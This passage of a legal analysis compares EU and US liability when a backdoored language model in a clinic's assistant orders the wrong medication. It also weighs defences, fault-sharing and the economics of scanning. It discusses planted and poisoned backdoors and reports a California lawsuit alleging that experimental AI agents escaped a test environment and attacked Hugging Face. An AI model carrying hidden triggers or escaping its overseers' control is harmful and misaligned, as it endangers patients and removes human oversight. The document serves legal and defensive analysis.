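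The developer could also argue that Article 55 regulates its procedures rather than the safety of a product, and that it protects against large-scale risks rather than one patient's injury. The patient could answer that a backdoor in a widely used model is a large-scale risk. The developer has the stronger textual argument against the presumption of defect, but a court could still treat a breach of Article 55 as evidence that the model lacked the safety the public was entitled to expect.

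Many developers implement these duties through a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires developers to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks systemic risks, and to record this in a safety framework. Breaching the code does not trigger the presumption because the code is not mandatory, but the patient's lawyer could use the framework to identify whose records to request.

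The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", such as software and connected devices. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must supply these products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and take care when integrating other companies' components. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that malicious actors are exploiting, but this duty would not cover a backdoor triggered accidentally by an ordinary order.

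Downloadable weights might qualify as a software component, although the Act defines software as computer code, which may not include weights. A model offered only through hosted access probably falls outside the Act unless it is part of a product for which the developer is responsible. The Act also excludes medical devices, so it would not cover the assistant if it is one. In that case, the most useful source for the patient may be the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already requires medical software to follow the state of the art, including in information security.

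| Duty | Does it cover a model alone? | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15: protection against data and model poisoning | No | No. It starts on 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 55: testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk | Yes, if the model has systemic risk | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act: security requirements | Possibly for downloaded weights, probably not for hosted access | No. They start on 11 December 2027 |
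| Cyber Resilience Act: reports of exploited vulnerabilities | Possibly for downloaded weights, probably not for hosted access | Yes |
| Medical Device Regulation: state-of-the-art software development | No, unless its maker intends it for medical use | Yes |

### Defects that arose after release

A company is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. This defence fails if the developer or an employee planted the backdoor before release, or if the backdoor came from poisoned training data, because in both cases it was already in the weights at release.

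The defence is also unavailable if the defect came from software, an update or a related service within the manufacturer's control. A developer that introduces a backdoor when it updates a hosted model therefore remains liable. Under the old "factory gate" principle, the decisive moment was when the product left the manufacturer. In a statement to the Bundestag, Schmidt-Kessel, a consumer law professor at the University of Bayreuth, described the move from that principle to manufacturer control as the central change.

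The same exception covers a missing update that was necessary to keep the product safe. If the developer learns of a way to activate harmful behaviour that did not make the model defective at release, and can supply a fix but does not, it cannot argue that the danger arose later. Under recital 51, however, a manufacturer is not liable for a missing fix if it supplied one and the product's owner failed to install it.

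The defence is most useful to a developer when someone else altered a downloaded copy. The developer can compare the copy's digital fingerprint with that of the original and test whether the original reacts to the same trigger. The developer must also show that the alteration was outside its control, which could be difficult if an open-weight licence counts as consent. A deployer that built its assistant on the altered copy cannot use this defence, because the backdoor was in the assistant from its first sale.

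### The integrator's design and third parties

The developer of a component is not liable if the final product's defect is attributable to that product's design or to instructions from its manufacturer. A developer would say that the deployer should never have let a language model order medication without a pharmacist's approval. The lack of that check may be a defect in the assistant, but it does not explain why the model chose the wrong drug. The defence therefore seems weak when the backdoor was already in the model.

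The developer's defence is stronger if the backdoor came from the deployer's fine-tuning data, because the developer could argue that it was following the deployer's instructions. No court has decided whether training examples count as instructions.

Both companies remain liable even if an attacker deliberately enters the trigger, because Recital 55 applies the rule on third parties to someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. However, if a thief publishes weights that the developer never released, the developer can argue that it did not place the model on the market. It has no such defence if a rogue employee plants a backdoor in a model that the company later sells, because the company chose to release the model.

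### The development risk defence

A company can also avoid liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, not to what the company actually knew. A deployer with hosted access therefore cannot rely on the defence merely because it never received the weights.

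The patient's best argument is that the defence covers unknown dangers, not known dangers that are hard to find in a particular product. Researchers had demonstrated backdoors in language models well before December 2026. In 1995 the Bundesgerichtshof refused the defence to a company whose reusable mineral-water bottle had exploded because of a fine crack, since the industry already knew such cracks occurred. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court took the same approach to blood infected with hepatitis C, even though no test could identify the infected bags when the first patients received them.

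A court in Amsterdam decided the other way in 1999, accepting the defence for blood containing HIV because the donor's infection was too recent for any test to reveal it. A developer would add that the Directive's test is whether anyone could discover "the defectiveness", which most naturally means the defect in this product. If knowing that backdoors exist were enough to defeat the defence, it would protect almost no software, because everyone knows that software can contain errors.

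Suppose that only the developer could, in principle, have discovered the backdoor, for example because an outsider had poisoned training data that the developer held. The developer would argue that nobody knew which documents to look for and that the patient is relying on hindsight. The patient could answer that the defence depends on what knowledge made possible, so a developer that could have traced the behaviour with a known method cannot use the defence merely because the search would have been inconvenient or expensive.

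The patient has the better argument for most planted and poisoned backdoors. A developer that planted a backdoor cannot claim it was undiscoverable. If an employee planted it secretly, the employee's knowledge does not count as scientific knowledge, but access records or a scan might still have revealed the change. The defence that a defect was undiscoverable is most plausible for unintended behaviour of a kind that no researcher had yet described.

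The company has the burden of proof. An expert could run every detection method known at the relevant time on a preserved copy of the model, without using the trigger discovered later. If one finds the backdoor, the defence should fail. If none does, the court has to choose between the approaches in the bottle and HIV cases, and the EU's Court of Justice has not settled which is right.

The relevant time is also uncertain. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the company placed the product on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Suppose a developer releases a hosted model in 2027, researchers publish a better scanner in 2028 and the patient is injured in 2029. The developer would prefer to be judged by what was known in 2027. The patient would cite recital 52, which mentions only the period of control, and argue that the developer should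 have used the new scanner. The patient's reading makes more sense for hosted models, since the developer could still have withdrawn or replaced the model.

EU countries can exclude the defence. They may keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of products, provided the exclusions are proportionate and serve the public interest. A country could therefore exclude the defence for medical AI but keep it for other software.

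| Country | Development risk defence |
|---|---|
| Finland | Excluded |
| Luxembourg | Excluded under the 1985 directive, with no known progress on a new law |
| Hungary | Restricted for medicines used as instructed |
| Germany | Available, except for genetic engineering products |
| Austria and the Netherlands | Available under the draft laws |

Reed Smith is the source for Finland, Hungary and Germany, and Wolf Theiss is the source for Austria. The *PLD implementation tracker* reports that the Dutch government saw no indication that excluding the defence would be desirable.

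### Time limits

The patient has three years to sue from the day they knew, or reasonably should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. If the clinic blames a nurse for the wrong order, the period may not start until the patient has reason to suspect the assistant. It may also start later for a claim against the developer than for one against the deployer, because patients rarely know which model a product contains.

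The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the company placed the product on the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not. The developer may have released its model before the deployer released the assistant, so the developer could argue that the claim against it expires first.

The ten-year period extends to 25 years if the patient could not sue in time because a personal injury was latent. Under recital 57, this covers injuries whose symptoms emerge slowly, such as organ damage that appears years after the patient took the wrong drug. The extension does not cover latent defects, so if the assistant went on sale in February 2027 and the backdoor first caused an immediate injury in March 2037, the patient would have no claim under the Directive. A backdoor set to activate in 2032 would do so within the ten years.

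### The clinic case

The table shows how the patient's €600,000 claim would probably end for each origin. It assumes that the new law applies, that the patient sued in time and showed that the model was at fault, and that both companies supplied their products commercially.

| Origin of the backdoor | Developer's best defence | Claim against the developer | Claim against the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
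| Developer planted it | None | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Rogue employee planted it | Development risk | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| Outsider poisoned the training data | Development risk | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| Someone altered a copy after release | The defect arose later | Probably fails, unless the developer controlled the alteration | Probably succeeds |
| Training produced it unintentionally | Development risk, or the deployer's instructions if its data caused the behaviour | Uncertain | Probably succeeds, unless the development risk defence applies |

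If the development risk defence succeeds for the developer, it may well protect the deployer too, because the test does not depend on what either company knew. The patient would then recover nothing under the Directive and would have to prove negligence or rely on another national claim. In Finland, the same patient could still recover the full €600,000.

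## Negligence and product liability in US law

In the United States, the patient in the clinic case would sue under tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. Most tort law is state law developed by judges, and unlike the EU Directive, it has no general rule that software is a product. The patient can sue for product liability, negligence or both. The licence between the developer and the deployer does not bind the patient, and courts generally disregard a seller's disclaimers when a defective new product injures someone. Businesses are in a weaker position because courts usually leave their financial losses to contract law.

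### Whether AI software is a product

Strict product liability grew out of accidents with physical goods. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that the manufacturer should pay even if it had not been careless, since it could insure against the risk and spread the cost among the public. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reasoning also fits most companies that train and deploy AI, but notes that no US jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products.

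Courts have to decide whether existing product liability rules apply to foundation models. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes other things if their distribution and use are similar enough. Courts have usually excluded information and ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be different. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it was not distributed commercially.

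The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with characters in the company's app. Federal judge Anne Conway in Florida let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She did not decide whether the company was liable, and no appeals court reviewed her ruling because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

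Later rulings have not settled the question. In *Patterson v. Meta* (July 2025), a divided New York appellate court dismissed product liability claims against social media companies over a mass shooting in Buffalo. The majority held that Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for other people's posts, applied even though the plaintiffs had framed their case as one about products. A developer is less likely to succeed with this defence, because its own model generates the wrong medication order.

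The assistant in the clinic case placed an order based on its own output, which makes it more like a faulty machine than like the mushroom book. If it had only suggested a dose for a doctor to consider, the companies could argue more convincingly that they had supplied information. A developer that offers hosted access could also call itself a service provider. Judge Conway's approach suggests a court should ask whether the defect lies in how the software works, but courts in other states do not have to follow it.

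### Manufacturing defect or design defect

Under the Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer took every possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. Some states also ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The classification matters because careful conduct is no defence to a manufacturing defect, whereas a plaintiff who alleges a design defect normally needs experts to show what the manufacturer should have built instead.

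A model's intended design is hard to identify. An inspector can compare a bottle with its specifications, but nobody specifies a model's weights in advance. The patient would point to the developer's own descriptions of how the model should behave. The developer would reply that its design was the training method and the data, and that training went as planned. It would add that every copy has the same flaw, which is typical of a design defect. But the legal test compares the product with what its maker intended, not with other copies. If a contaminated ingredient gets into every tablet a factory makes, all of them still depart from the formula.

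A backdoor planted by a rogue employee is the clearest example of a manufacturing defect, because the employee added it against the developer's wishes.

Poisoned training data resembles a contaminated ingredient, so the patient has a good argument for a manufacturing defect here too. The developer could answer that it chose to train on public web pages and that the risk of poison was part of that design. The patient can claim both a manufacturing defect and a design defect. If the court accepts the developer's argument, the patient would propose better filtering as the alternative design and would need evidence that the filtering would have caught the poisoned documents.

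If the developer planted the backdoor, the model matches its intended design, so the defect is one of design. This classification gives the developer little protection, because the same model without the backdoor is an obvious alternative design. If the backdoor is a trigger for recognising copies of the model, it has some legitimate use, which a court would have to weigh against the danger. A developer that knowingly exposed patients to a serious risk could also have to pay punitive damages.

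Unintended behaviour is usually also a design problem, because the developer chose the data and methods that produced the model. The patient would need to show that different data, further training or an output check would have prevented the injury without making the product much worse or more expensive. Even if an expert can trace the behaviour to a pattern in the training data, as Murray and colleagues often did, the developer would argue that it had no reason to look for that pattern before the injury.

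| Origin of the backdoor | Most likely classification | Would the developer's care be a defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer planted it | Design defect | Not a realistic defence |
| Rogue employee planted it | Manufacturing defect | No |
| Outsider poisoned the training data | Probably a manufacturing defect | Probably not |
| Someone altered a copy after release | No defect in the original developer's product | It normally does not need one |
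| Training produced it unintentionally | Probably a design defect | In effect yes, if no reasonable alternative design was available |

The patient may not know the origin when the case begins. The Restatement lets a jury infer that a product was defective when an accident is the kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. The patient then does not have to identify the kind of defect. But language models also make ordinary mistakes, so the inference is much stronger if the same order keeps producing the same wrong drug.

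### Component suppliers

The deployer sells the finished assistant, so it is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect in the underlying model, even if the deployer had only hosted access to that model. Under the Restatement, the developer, as a component supplier, is liable if the model itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the developer substantially participated in integrating the model into the assistant and the integration made the assistant defective. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway allowed a claim against Google to proceed on the second basis because the complaint alleged that Google had helped integrate its models into the app.

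A company that supplies a sound, general-purpose component is normally not liable when a buyer uses it for an unsuitable purpose. A developer could rely on this rule if its model made only ordinary mistakes and the deployer let it order medication without a pharmacist's approval. The rule would give the developer little protection if the model already contained a backdoor when delivered, because the component would not have been sound.

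Strict liability applies to companies that distribute products commercially, which can include giving a product away to promote a business. A developer that releases free weights to attract paying customers could therefore be strictly liable to an injured patient, whatever its licence says about warranties. A hobbyist who uploads an altered model would normally be liable only for negligence or deliberate harm.

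### Duty and reasonable care

The patient can sue for negligence whether or not the model is a product. To win, the patient must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. A company whose own conduct creates a risk of physical injury usually owes a duty to the people it could foreseeably injure.

The law is less settled on whether a company must protect others against outside attackers. In *Bland v. Urology of Greater Atlanta* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals recognised a duty to protect personal information against foreseeable data breaches. The court had not addressed the question before, according to the law firm FMG's *Emerging issues in data breach litigation*. The case concerned stolen data rather than a corrupted model, but it supports the patient's argument that a company must take reasonable steps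 to secure something it holds that would be dangerous to others if an intruder gained access to it.

Courts often judge reasonable care by weighing the burden of a precaution against the probability and seriousness of the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this approach as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). For a developer, the relevant precautions include limiting who can change the weights, recording every change, checking where training data came from, scanning the finished model and investigating alarms. A deployer can compare each order with the patient's record.

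A developer cannot defend itself simply by proving that few competitors scan for backdoors. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The patient could cite this case alongside Reese and colleagues' recommendations on testing models before critical use. The developer would reply that a radio reliably receives forecasts, while a scanner can miss a backdoor and raise false alarms.

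### Causation

The patient must also show that reasonable care would probably have prevented the injury, so a claim can fail even against a company that was plainly careless. Suppose the developer never scanned its model. If an expert runs Microsoft's scanner on a preserved copy and it finds nothing, the failure to scan made no difference. That result is quite possible when the wrong orders vary from patient to patient.

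The patient may have a stronger claim based on a precaution other than detecting the backdoor. Access records might show that a dismissed employee's account was still active when someone changed the weights, and that closing the account would have prevented the change. Against the deployer, the patient could argue that automatically checking orders against the medical record would have stopped the wrong one, whatever caused it. This argument does not depend on whether the backdoor could have been detected.

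The company may then say that nobody could have foreseen such a strange failure. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact way it happened was. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a company cannot deny foreseeability by pointing to an AI agent's unpredictability, because unpredictability is part of the known risk. A wrong prescription is a foreseeable result of letting a language model order medication, even if nobody foresaw the particular trigger.

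### When a third party's crime relieves the developer

If an outsider poisoned the data, the developer will argue that the outsider caused the injury. An unexpected crime can be a superseding cause, which is a later event that ends the original wrongdoer's responsibility. But a crime does not relieve a company of liability if the company was negligent in failing to guard against it, as when a hotel leaves its locks broken and a burglar gets in.

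Researchers had shown by October 2025 that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor, so a developer that trained a model after that date would struggle to call data poisoning unforeseeable. The developer has a better defence if it took reasonable precautions and a skilled attacker defeated them, because it was not negligent. The patient would then have to rely on strict liability.

Employers are normally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. Sabotage out of personal anger usually falls outside that rule, so the patient would have to prove that the developer was careless in hiring or supervising the employee or in controlling access. A manufacturing defect claim is simpler, because the patient would have to prove only that the backdoor was in the model when the developer supplied it.

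Tampering after release is different. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal court in New York ruled for the manufacturer and the shop after a woman died from a Tylenol capsule that an unknown person had filled with cyanide. The product was safe when it left the manufacturer, and its packaging had several tamper-resistant features. A developer whose original weights contain no backdoor is in a similar position when a stranger uploads an altered copy. Publishing a digital fingerprint that users can check their copy against would strengthen the developer's defence.

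### The economic loss rule

The economic loss rule stops businesses from using tort law to recover losses that contract law should govern. The US Supreme Court applied it to product liability in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), in which turbines on oil tankers broke down and damaged only themselves. The Court reasoned that the buyers had lost the benefit of their bargain and could have negotiated a better warranty. The decision concerned maritime law, but most states have a similar rule, with varying scope.

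The economic loss rule almost certainly bars the deployer from recovering its €1.5 million in tort, because the loss is purely economic. The deployer therefore has to rely on its contract with the developer, subject to any liability cap.

The clinic's corrupted records are a closer case, because the rule generally does not prevent claims for damage to property other than the defective product. In *Saratoga Fishing v. J.M. Martinac* (1997), the Supreme Court held that equipment a fishing boat's first owner had added was separate from the boat. By analogy, records that the clinic created are separate from the assistant.

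The clinic still faces two obstacles. Courts disagree on whether data count as property for this purpose, and some states apply the economic loss rule even when a product damages a business's other property, if the parties could have expected such damage when they made their contract. In *Neibarger v. Universal Cooperatives* (1992), the Michigan Supreme Court held that dairy farmers whose milking systems had harmed their cows could sue only under sales law. A clinic that buys software to handle its records can similarly expect that faulty software might corrupt them.

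If the clinic overcomes both obstacles, it can sue the developer directly. The cap in the developer's licence would not bind the clinic, since the clinic never signed that licence. A cap in the clinic's contract with the deployer would normally protect only the deployer, so a clinic that could recover just €50,000 from the deployer might claim the remaining €850,000 from the developer.

Fraud is the main exception to the economic loss rule for a business with a contract, although states differ on how far the exception extends. A deployer that can prove concealment may therefore have a tort claim in addition to the contract arguments described earlier.

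The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some victims of hacking to sue, but it rules out civil claims under the Act for the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware, software or firmware. A deployer therefore cannot use the Act to sue a developer that carelessly trained a model on poisoned data. The exclusion does not affect negligence claims under state law, and it does not protect anyone who deliberately planted a backdoor to damage computers.

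Even against a deliberate wrongdoer, the claimant must prove one of several listed consequences, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year, physical injury, or interference with a person's medical treatment. The clinic case would meet that condition. It is less clear whether someone who only posts poisoned text on a public website, where the developer's software collects it, has committed an offence under the Act.

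### *Delta v. CrowdStrike*

Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike over an ordinary software failure shows how a business may try to avoid both the economic loss rule and a contractual cap on liability. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, the security company that later tested DeepSeek-R1, released a faulty update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its direct losses at over $500 million.

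*Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*, an encyclopedia article, reports that Delta's contract with CrowdStrike capped liability at twice the fees for the subscription term and excluded consequential losses, but that neither limit applied to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Gross negligence is a more extreme failure than ordinary carelessness, and many courts define it as the absence of even slight care. Delta Air Lines (2024) therefore alleged gross negligence in its complaint, along with computer trespass, fraud, breach of contract and a defective product. It withdrew the product liability claim before the court ruled, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, so the case produced no decision on whether the software was a product.

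On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia let Delta's gross negligence claim against CrowdStrike continue. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) quotes the judge's observation that, on Delta's account, testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error. A backdoor case would be harder because a developer could test a backdoored model on thousands of computers and see nothing wrong. A deployer would therefore need evidence of something worse than inadequate testing, such as evidence that the developer ignored a scan alarm.

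Judge Ellerbe rejected Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* quotes the judge's reasoning that both companies were sophisticated businesses that could have agreed to avoid the rule. Deployers could therefore ask for a clause that preserves their tort claims. According to CrowdStrike, in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, the gross negligence claim survived only because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship", which courts rarely recognise between businesses dealing at arm's length. If that is right, most deployers would find it hard to follow Delta's example.

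Delta's computer trespass claim rests instead on its allegations that it had opted out of automatic updates and that CrowdStrike knowingly changed its computers anyway. Georgia's computer crime statute, as reproduced by WomensLaw, lets victims recover damages, expressly including lost profits. A deployer could make a similar claim if a developer pushed a backdoored model onto the deployer's own machines without permission. With ordinary hosted access, the developer changes only its own servers, so a deployer would have to argue that the model entered or altered the deployer's systems in a way the contract did not authorise.

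Reports differ on the fraud claim. Transportation Today says the claim was dismissed, while The Star says the judge allowed a narrower version, in which Delta alleges that CrowdStrike falsely promised not to introduce an "unauthorized back door" into its computers. Both can be right if the judge rejected only the broader claim. Delta is referring to a hidden route into its computers rather than a trigger in a model, but a developer that falsely promised its customers a model free of hidden behaviour could face a similar allegation.

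The ruling only allowed these claims to proceed, under a Georgia standard that favours plaintiffs at this stage. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to stay in the single-digit millions. CrowdStrike stated in its annual report of 5 March 2026 (under *Commitments and Contingencies*) that the parties were still exchanging evidence. The report also covers a negligence lawsuit by airline passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike. A federal court in Texas dismissed the lawsuit in June 2025, and the passengers appealed. Because the court relied on a federal law about airline services, its decision offers little guidance for other industries on claims by people who lose money through faulty software but have no contract with its maker.

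A gross negligence claim is most valuable if the licence lifts its cap on liability for such claims, as OpenAI's does but Anthropic's does not. State law may lift the cap even if the licence doesn't. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court refused to let a fire alarm company rely on its liability limits if it had been grossly negligent.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

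The most prominent US case about a developer's safeguards is *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, which the state filed on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier warning signs, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, and later admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

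California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the public shares. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the state accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety. The state seeks court orders and civil penalties, so the case would not directly compensate a business or patient that suffered a loss.

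The case concerns agents that escaped during testing, not a trigger hidden in a licensed model, but the state's reasoning could still help a claimant in a backdoor case. The state argues in its complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and tested them without proper oversight. A patient could similarly argue that a developer knew about data poisoning, publicly described its safeguards and then failed to apply them. If a court accepted the state's argument, developers would find it harder to blame their models' unpredictability.

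The nuisance claim is less useful. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have to pay for protection from OpenAI's experiments. Wrong orders and corrupted records at one clinic probably do not interfere with a public right, because they affect particular victims, but a backdoor in a model that thousands of hospitals use might. All of these allegations remain unproven.

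### How juries share fault

When several parties contributed to an injury, a US jury usually assigns each a percentage of fault. State law then determines how much each defendant can be made to pay. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, which the EU Directive also uses, the victim can collect the full amount from any liable defendant. Some states apply joint and several liability only to defendants above a certain percentage of fault.

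Suppose a jury assigns 50% of the fault for the patient's injury to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 20% to the clinic, and the deployer is bankrupt.

| State rule | Patient recovers if all can pay | Patient recovers if the deployer cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | €600,000 | €420,000, unless the state redistributes the missing share |
| Joint and several liability | €600,000 | €600,000 |
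| Joint and several liability only from 51% of the fault | €600,000 | €420,000, unless the state redistributes the missing share |

An unknown attacker creates a similar gap if the jury can assign fault to someone who is not in court. Under a separate Restatement on the apportionment of liability, a company that negligently failed to protect the victim from that attack would also pay the attacker's share, but not every state follows this Restatement. In 2026, Colorado adopted a rule that divides fault between AI developers and deployers, but it applies only to discrimination claims over certain automated decisions, so it would not cover a wrong medication order.

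Jurors may also want to blame the AI system, which cannot pay anything. An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, published in November 2026, tested what happens to that blame among 199 US participants. Each participant judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted business data. They first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI system could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Finally, participants learned how two legal rules would turn their percentages into money, and could revise their answers while a calculator showed the result.

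About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. After the researchers excluded the system, part of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 sets of answers (73%). This figure overstates the shift, because scaling up everyone else's share proportionally also raises the victim's and user's percentages. The victim or user received more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 sets of answers (27%).

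In the case about deleted data, which most resembles the clinic's corrupted records, the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants assigned the victim an average of 41% of the fault once they could no longer blame the AI system. A clinic without backups could be assigned a similar share, and a slightly higher one would end its claim in states where victims who are at least half at fault recover nothing.

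Participants rarely changed their findings to avoid such a bar or to trigger joint and several liability. After participants learned about one of these rules, 10 of 258 sets of answers (3.9%) crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the comparison group. A combined analysis found a small shift of 3.9 percentage points in favour of victims, but no single rule of the four had a clear effect. One participant reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to allow compensation, and gave nearly the same explanation as before.

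The participants read short descriptions and answered alone online, whereas real jurors hear evidence and deliberate. None of the cases involved a backdoor. The study also treated the developer and the deployer as one party, because Nguyen and colleagues expect such companies to divide losses mainly by contract. The study suggests that a jury might blame the clinic for trusting the assistant, but it does not show how a jury would divide fault between the two companies.

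### The clinic case

The table applies to cases where the backdoor was in the model when the developer supplied it, the court treats the assistant as a product, and the patient was not at fault.

| Loss | Claim against the developer | Claim against the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's injury, €600,000 | Strict liability for a manufacturing defect, or a design defect or negligence claim that needs more evidence | Strict liability for a manufacturing defect, or negligence in letting the assistant order medication without a check |
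| Clinic's records, €900,000 | Possible in tort if the records count as other property and the state's economic loss rule allows it | Mainly in contract, subject to any cap |
| Deployer's shutdown and refunds, €1,500,000 | Contract only, unless it can prove fraud or, in some states, gross negligence or computer trespass | Not applicable |

The patient has the best chance of winning if a rogue employee or a poisoned document caused the backdoor, because the developer's precautions would then probably not matter. The chance is worst if the behaviour was unintended and the court sees no reasonable alternative design for the model. Even then, the patient could argue that the deployer should have designed the assistant to require a pharmacist's approval.

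The patient could also sue the clinic if its staff carelessly accepted an obviously wrong order. Courts usually treat clinics as providers of a service rather than sellers of the products they use, so the patient would have to prove negligence.

If the deployer pays the patient €600,000 for a defect that came entirely from the model, many states would let it recover the full amount from the developer. The developer would invoke the cap in its licence, which could reduce the payment to €400,000. The deployer could claim more if it proved gross negligence and the licence or state law lifted both the cap and the exclusion of consequential losses. It could then claim its own losses of €1.5 million plus anything it had paid to the patient and the clinic, up to a total of €3 million.

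## Whether liability makes it worth looking for backdoors

The rules described so far determine who pays after a backdoor does harm. They may also prevent some of that harm, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to look for backdoors. With the figures used below, a developer with many customers has good reason to run a basic scan but much less reason to search thoroughly, and a deployer with hosted access has almost no reason to search.

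### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the US legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply should pay for it, regardless of fault. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that the aim is to minimise the combined cost of accidents, precautions, spreading losses and running the legal system. The developer can usually avoid harm from a hidden backdoor most cheaply, because it has the weights and training records and can scan one model on behalf of every customer. The deployer may be better placed to prevent wrong orders in general, because it controls what the assistant does with the model's answers.

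In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, models how liability affects a company that can spend money to make accidents less likely. The ideal amount of spending minimizes the sum of that spending and the expected harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm it causes, so its own expected costs equal that sum and it spends the ideal amount. Under negligence, it pays for harm only if its precautions fall short of the court's standard. If the court sets the standard at the ideal level, the company meets it and spends the same amount as under strict liability.

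Strict liability and negligence have different effects on precautions that courts cannot easily judge, such as research. A court can ask whether a developer ran a known scanner but can hardly decide how much the developer should have spent on inventing a better one. Strict liability still gives the developer a reason to invent one, because a better scanner reduces the compensation it expects to pay. This argument builds on Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which distinguished how carefully a company does something from how much of it the company does.

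Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs average a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. Insurance can compensate them more cheaply, so on this view the case for liability depends largely on whether it prevents accidents.

### When a test pays for itself

A company that considers only its own finances will test a model when

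s · p · d · L > c

Here s is the share of the loss the company would bear, p is the chance that the model contains a harmful backdoor, d is the chance that the test finds it, L is the total loss, and c is the cost of the test. Everyone affected, taken together, bears the whole loss, so for them s is 1.

In the clinic case, L is €3 million. Suppose p is 1%, d is 60% and c is €10,000. The test is then worth 1% × 60% × €3 million, or €18,000, to all parties combined, which is more than its €10,000 cost.

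Suppose also that the patient recovers €600,000 from the developer, and that a cap of one year's fees limits the developer's payment for the business losses to €400,000. The developer then bears €1 million in total, and the deployer, which compensates the clinic in full, bears the other €2 million.

| Who decides whether to test | Loss at stake | Value of the test | Worth €10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
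| Everyone together, one deployer | €3,000,000 | €18,000 | Yes |
| Developer with one such customer | €1,000,000 | €6,000 | No |
| Developer with 50 such customers | €50,000,000 | €300,000 | Yes |
| Deployer holding the weights | €2,000,000 | €12,000 | Yes |
| Deployer with hosted access | €2,000,000 | Close to €0 | No |

The developer would not test for backdoors if it had only one customer. But its customers all use the same weights, so one test covers them all, and two customers are enough to justify the test.

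A deployer that holds the weights would have just enough reason to test even if it considered only its own interests. The test would be worth less than €10,000 if the chance of finding the backdoor fell below 50%. For a deployer with hosted access, a set of test prompts that revealed 5% of backdoors would be worth €1,000.

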